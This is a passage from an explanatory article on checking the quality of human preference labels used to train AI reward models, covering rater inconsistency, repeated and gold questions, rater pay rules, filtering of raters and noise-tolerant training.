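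A developer could reply that raters are more like trained inspectors than survey respondents, because a company may want its rules applied consistently and have no interest in measuring public opinion. That is a fair objection to demanding a representative sample. OpenAI acknowledged that InstructGPT reflected the preferences of its labellers and researchers rather than humanity's. But even with inspectors, a factory manager who sees that 95% of parts passed would want to know whether inspectors could mark a part as "uncertain", and what happened to those parts.

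OpenAI's 2022 paper documents its labelling more fully than the general criticism might suggest. It includes screenshots of the labelling screen, excerpts from the instructions, agreement rates, and the demographics of the 19 labellers who answered a voluntary survey. It also states that OpenAI dropped ties. But Lambert writes that companies often keep cutting-edge research on training methods hidden, and Kilcher and colleagues note that human feedback data often remains proprietary.

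The most useful additional information developers could publish about preference labels would be the exact options and instructions, how often raters used each option, and what the training software did with the answers. A dataset with 20% ties needs different treatment from one whose raters had no tie button, even if both end up as rows marked "chosen" and "rejected".

### The same screen with different raters

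These records can't isolate the effect of any one option, because the projects also differ in their raters, tasks and AI systems. Sun and colleagues' annotators recorded ties about three times as often as the median for Chatbot Arena, but they were mostly comparing answers to questions with known solutions, where two correct answers naturally tie. Arena visitors asked their own questions and judged the answers however they liked.

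Even within one project, changing the raters can matter more than preventing slips would. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. OpenAI hired a second group from the same vendors without a screening test, and these labellers agreed 77.3% of the time using the same interface. The 4.7-point difference is more than twice the 1.9 points that a perfect device would add by removing a 2% slip rate, according to the earlier calculation. If OpenAI had also given the second group an interface that blocked more choices, readers could easily have credited the interface for the improvement.

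The choice of questions also affects how much preferences vary. Lee compared Chatbot Arena with MT-Bench, a benchmark where people judge answers to a fixed set of questions. For the same pairs of systems, preferences varied about 1.5 times as much from question to question in Chatbot Arena as in MT-Bench.

A site like Chatbot Arena could isolate the effect by hiding the tie button from a random half of its visitors. If the tie rate were the median 11.4% and 70% of forced votes again went to the longer response, that response's share of the vote would be 2.3 points higher than if ties counted as half votes. The site would need about 7,000 independent votes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

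## Finding bad labels after they are given

A labelling screen limits which answers raters can give, but it can't show whether they would give the same answers on another day. Developers have to check that after raters submit their labels, which is the kind of inspection Shingo wanted factories to rely on less.

### When the same person gives different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for raters who contradicted themselves. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people talked to AI systems about topics they chose and scored the responses, without guidelines on what made a response good. For *PluriHarms* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues asked 100 people to score the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible).

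Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find similar items that the same person had scored. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 (20%) in PRISM and 240 out of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

Both counts include many differences that may have been justified. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical requests and responses. Nearly all the others had the same request but a different response, which may have deserved a different score. An appendix reports 43,933 similar pairs for PRISM, 55% of them inconsistent. Those pairs seem to have been matched only by request, so that count probably has the same problem.

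The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of requests. In four of these pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues judged one request more harmful than the other. In 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the rater agreed with them, scoring the more harmful request more than 15 points higher.

The clearest failures were less common, making up 78 of the 673 cases (11.6%). In 47 of them, a rater gave scores more than 30 points apart to two requests that meant the same thing. In the other 31, a rater scored the less harmful request more than 15 points higher than the more harmful one.

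Differences in wording caused both systematic and random noise. One rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The average score was 80 for one and 65 for the other, so the wording also shifted scores systematically. For two requests about reverse-engineering an app, 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48 and 49. Adding raters would reduce the random noise but not the systematic noise.

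### A greeting scored 10, 50 and 100

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 PRISM cases in which a person gave conflicting scores to the same response from the same AI system. In one, a user wrote "Hello" and the system replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The user scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. All three are valid scores, so no input rule would have blocked them.

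The researchers sorted the cases by their likely cause:

| Likely cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | The "Hello" exchange |
| Preference formed on the spot | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 (2%) | A response agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

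The Kanye West answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater was thinking about. The rater who gave 47 to a repeated message probably hadn't read it.

The 57% is the share of non-attitudes among 44 cases that the researchers selected for being inconsistent, not among preference labels in general. The researchers also classified the cases by judgement. They put all 18 conflicts over greetings, thanks and similar exchanges in the non-attitude category, which was almost inevitable because they partly defined a non-attitude by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content.

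The scores could have other explanations. The "Hello" rater may have entered one score by accident, or judged the reply by its friendliness one day and its usefulness the next. Inattention probably isn't the whole explanation, since Ghafouri and colleagues report inconsistencies even among raters who passed attention checks.

### Asking the same question twice

PRISM happened to contain repeated items, but a developer can also add them deliberately. Liu, Wang and colleagues recommend adding them to check raters because nobody has to know the right answer.

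Suppose a rater judges a share h of pairs carefully and guesses on the rest. When guessing, the rater gives the same answer twice half the time. When judging carefully, the rater changes their answer with probability d. The chance of a match on a repeated pair is therefore:

chance of a match = h(1 − d) + (1 − h)/2

If d is 5%, a fully careful rater matches 95% of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of pairs matches 86% of the time. A developer would need roughly 50 repeated pairs for an 80% chance of catching the second rater, with a 5% risk of wrongly flagging the first.

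An expert would have to check many more labels to tell these raters apart. If a careful rater agrees with the expert 72% of the time, as in OpenAI's summary project, a rater who guesses on a fifth of pairs agrees about 68% of the time. The expert would need to check about 660 labels to detect that difference just as reliably. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that a company with enough experts to do this could have them label the data instead.

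The advantage of repeats depends on careful raters rarely changing their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people preferred the same response again only 68% of the time after three days. If careful raters change their minds that often, the developer needs more than 1,000 repeats to detect someone who guesses on a fifth of pairs, and checking against an expert works better. The 68% may be too low for careful raters, since some people in the study may have been careless, but a developer should measure this rate before relying on repeats.

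Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 20 other items in between so that raters don't remember their answers. In their example, five raters label 2,000 items each at $0.50 per label. Repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to the $5,000 labelling cost and gives each rater 100 repeats.

They also suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to detect only serious problems. Suppose a developer flags any rater whose answers match on 15 or fewer of 20 repeats. With d at 5%, this rule catches 99% of random clickers and wrongly flags 0.3% of careful raters, but it catches only 14% of raters who guess on a fifth of pairs.

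When a pair is repeated, the two responses should swap sides. Otherwise, someone who always clicks the left-hand button will look perfectly consistent. Even then, neither this check nor a search for cycles catches someone who always picks the longer response.

Repeats can also show which labels deserve more weight. In the memory study, people who had called a response "much better" chose it again 74% of the time, compared with 59% for "slightly better". The researchers therefore trained and tested their model only on the 291 strong preferences and left out 382 weaker ones. By the agreement formula used for the summary project, each weaker label carried about a third as much information as a strong one, so leaving them out lost about as much information as discarding 140 strong preferences. This rough estimate, based on 75 repeats, suggests giving weak preferences less weight in training instead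 of none.

### Questions with known answers

A gold question is an item with a known answer that the developer hides among the ordinary ones. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that a gold question should have a nearly certain answer and look like any other item. If raters can recognise gold questions, they can save their effort for those.

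Writing good gold questions by hand is slow, so the researchers used a reward model to find pairs with a clear winner. On most of the six preference datasets they tested, the reward model matched the recorded label more than 90% of the time on the 10% of pairs where it was most certain. They suggest experts could then remove unsuitable pairs.

They tested this with 90 online workers, who judged which of two responses was safer. Each worker answered nine questions, two of which were checks, and could earn a bonus of half the base pay by passing both. For half the workers, the checks were ordinary-looking gold questions. For the other half, the same two questions included an instruction to select a particular response. The table shows accuracy on the other seven questions.

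| Type of check | Workers who passed both | Workers who failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking gold question | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Question with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated better and worse workers by 11 points, and the instructed ones by 7. That difference is small for 45 workers per group, especially as one question in seven is worth 14 points. The experiment also had no group without checks or a bonus, so it doesn't show that either made people more careful.

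Gold questions may have done better partly because they measure the same skill as the rest of the task. A rater who reads everything but judges safety poorly can follow an instruction to click Response 2 and still fail a gold question. Developers should look at why a rater failed, since someone who misunderstood the criteria may only need better instructions.

A reward model can also pass its biases into the checks. If it overrates long answers, it will wrongly prefer the longer answer in some of the comparisons it is most certain about, and raters who correctly choose the shorter one will lose their bonus.

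Gold questions can't cover matters of taste, such as a choice between two good poems. Easy gold questions also can't catch a rater who reads the easy pairs and guesses on the hard ones.

Pass marks also need to allow for slips. If a bonus requires a perfect score on 20 gold questions, a careful rater who clicks the wrong button 2% of the time has a 33% chance of losing the bonus. An undo button would make the test fairer.

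### Paying for careful work

Liu, Wang and colleagues also studied how to base raters' pay on these checks. In their model, the company announces a pay rule, and the rater then decides how much care to take. The company can't observe that care and sees only the results of n checked labels. The researchers calculated how much worse the company does than it would if it could observe the rater's care perfectly.

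With a single bonus for passing, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checks. With pay that rises steadily with the share of checks passed, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Going from 100 to 400 checks therefore cuts the shortfall by a factor of about 2.3 with the single bonus and 4 with the steadily rising pay.

Bonuses do worse because a rater gains almost nothing from extra care once they are almost sure to pass. As the company checks more labels, the result depends less on luck, so the rater can safely aim closer to the pass mark. With proportional pay, extra care always earns more money. The one advantage Liu, Cai and colleagues see in the bonus is that the company can set a minimum standard and has clearer control over how much care raters take.

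These results are mathematical, and neither paper compared the two pay rules on real raters. The model also assumes that care is the only thing that affects whether a rater passes. In practice, if pay depends on matching repeated answers, the easiest way to earn it is to follow a fixed rule such as "pick the longer one". A bonus also does little to prevent slips, because raters don't intend them.

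### Removing inconsistent raters

A developer who finds an unreliable rater can discard that person's labels, but this may also discard honest opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of discarding labels on the PluriHarms data. They sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided that variation by the variation in the same number of the rater's scores drawn at random. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores varied as much within a theme as in general, which the researchers treated as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

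The half of raters with the lower ratios gave scores 13.2 points higher on average, meaning they saw more harm. The researchers conclude that inconsistent raters bias the data towards leniency.

However, the ratio can penalise careful people. Li and colleagues deliberately included mild and severe requests and aimed for 64% of requests to fall near the middle of the harm scale. A rater who gives 10 to a harmless question about school records and 95 to a stalker's request has made a useful distinction, but looks less consistent than one who gives every privacy request an 80. Keeping only raters with low ratios may therefore favour people who rate every request on a topic as harmful.

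The paper reports that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts, but its appendix suggests a lower figure. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Compared with draws from all raters, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% probably combines the two, since together they make 28 prompts, or 18.7%. If so, filtering out inconsistent raters changed the verdict for 11.3% of prompts.

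Even 11.3% is a large change, though many of these requests were borderline, so their verdicts were easy to flip. The change doesn't show that the new verdicts were better. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting labels this way improves a reward model.

They found that traits such as age, education and politics barely predicted who was inconsistent. The filter is therefore less likely to exclude mainly one demographic group, but developers also can't avoid inconsistent labelling by recruiting people with different traits.

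### Filtering labels from ordinary users

Chatbot users who occasionally choose between two responses are harder to check than paid raters. They ask their own questions, so the developer can't easily insert gold questions or repeats. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes generating the two responses with models of unequal quality. Attentive users should choose the better model's response more often, while careless users should choose each about equally.

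If attentive users prefer the stronger model 74% of the time, a user who guesses on half the comparisons should choose it 62% of the time, and one who always guesses should choose it 50% of the time. An algorithm uses these choices to estimate how attentive each user is, and the developer trains only on labels from the more attentive users.

Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users with 50 labels each. Attentive choices came from a reward model, and careless ones from coin tosses. Keeping only the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised the trained model's win rate against its original version by 1 to 6 percentage points, for example from 58% to 64%. But when both responses came from the same model, filtering left the win rate at 59%. Filtering by the simulated users' true attentiveness would have raised it to 67%.

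Real users are likely to be harder to filter because their preferences differ. Someone who likes short, plain answers might choose the weaker model 60% of the time after reading every word. The algorithm can't represent this preference, so it would treat the user as inattentive. This problem couldn't appear in the simulation because one reward model determined the preferences of all the attentive users. In a real system, the filter might remove the people whose preferences the developer knows least about.

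The method also assumes that the stronger model wins equally often on every user's questions. If that model is better at programming but no better at poetry, an attentive user who asks about poetry will look careless. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking the questions into account.

### Training that allows for errors

A developer can keep suspect labels and use a training method designed for data with some wrong labels. Liu, Wang and colleagues list two such approaches, label smoothing and robust loss functions, which reduce the influence of bad labels.

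Normally, each label pushes the reward model towards a 100% probability that the chosen response is better. With label smoothing, the target might be 90% instead. A single wrong label then stops widening the gap between the two responses' rewards at about 2.2, rather than widening it indefinitely.

The developer can also put the flip rate into the Bradley–Terry formula. In the earlier example, flipping 10% of clicks shrank the fitted reward gap from 1 to 0.78. If the developer knows the flip rate, they can reverse the calculation and recover the gap of 1. But if they assume 10% when the true rate is 5%, they will estimate the gap at 1.15, which is too high.

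Correcting the gap doesn't restore the information lost to the flips, so the developer still needs more labels. It also doesn't remove systematic bias, such as a bias towards long answers.

More complex methods can give each rater or item its own error rate. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that these methods could fit many patterns of inconsistency, but argue that different causes need different remedies. A developer might exclude scores for "Hello" but keep the two scores for the Kanye West answer, which show that the rater saw merit in both readings. A model that treats both cases as noise does not separate them.

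### What to prevent and what to look for

Preventing a slip usually takes less time than finding it later. Suppose a rater makes 1,000 comparisons at a minute each and slips on 2% of them. Restating each choice for three seconds adds 50 minutes and gives the rater a chance to correct the 20 slips. Repeating every comparison adds 1,000 minutes. Slips would then cause about 39 mismatches between the first and second labels, but changes of mind would cause mismatches too, and the developer still wouldn't know which of the two labels was wrong.

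Other faults only show up across many labels:

| Fault | Prevention | Inspection | Better place to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stray click | Restate the choice and offer an undo button | Repeated items | Prevention |
| Response that only repeats the user's message | Software compares the two texts | Repeated items | Prevention |
| Scale read backwards | Put words on the buttons | Gold questions; agreement with other raters | Both, since each is cheap |
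| Guessing on hard pairs | A "can't tell" button, which helps only honest raters | Repeated items | Inspection |
| Always choosing the longer response | None that also allows honest votes for long responses | Gold questions with a shorter correct answer | Inspection |
| Different ideas of what "helpful" means | Instructions with examples | Interviews; comparisons between groups of raters | Inspection, then better instructions |

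The last fault is especially easy to miss. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can pass every repeat, because each applies the same meaning every time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they reach their judgements. The interviews are part of their most thorough set of checks, which adds at least 50% to the cost of labelling and so makes most sense for a large or widely used dataset.

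Inspection is most useful when it leads to a change in the task. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend leaving greetings and similar exchanges out of preference data, or asking only whether the response is acceptable. A developer who stops asking for a score out of 100 on greetings prevents the same conflict for every later rater, whereas deleting the three "Hello" scores cleans only one rater's data.
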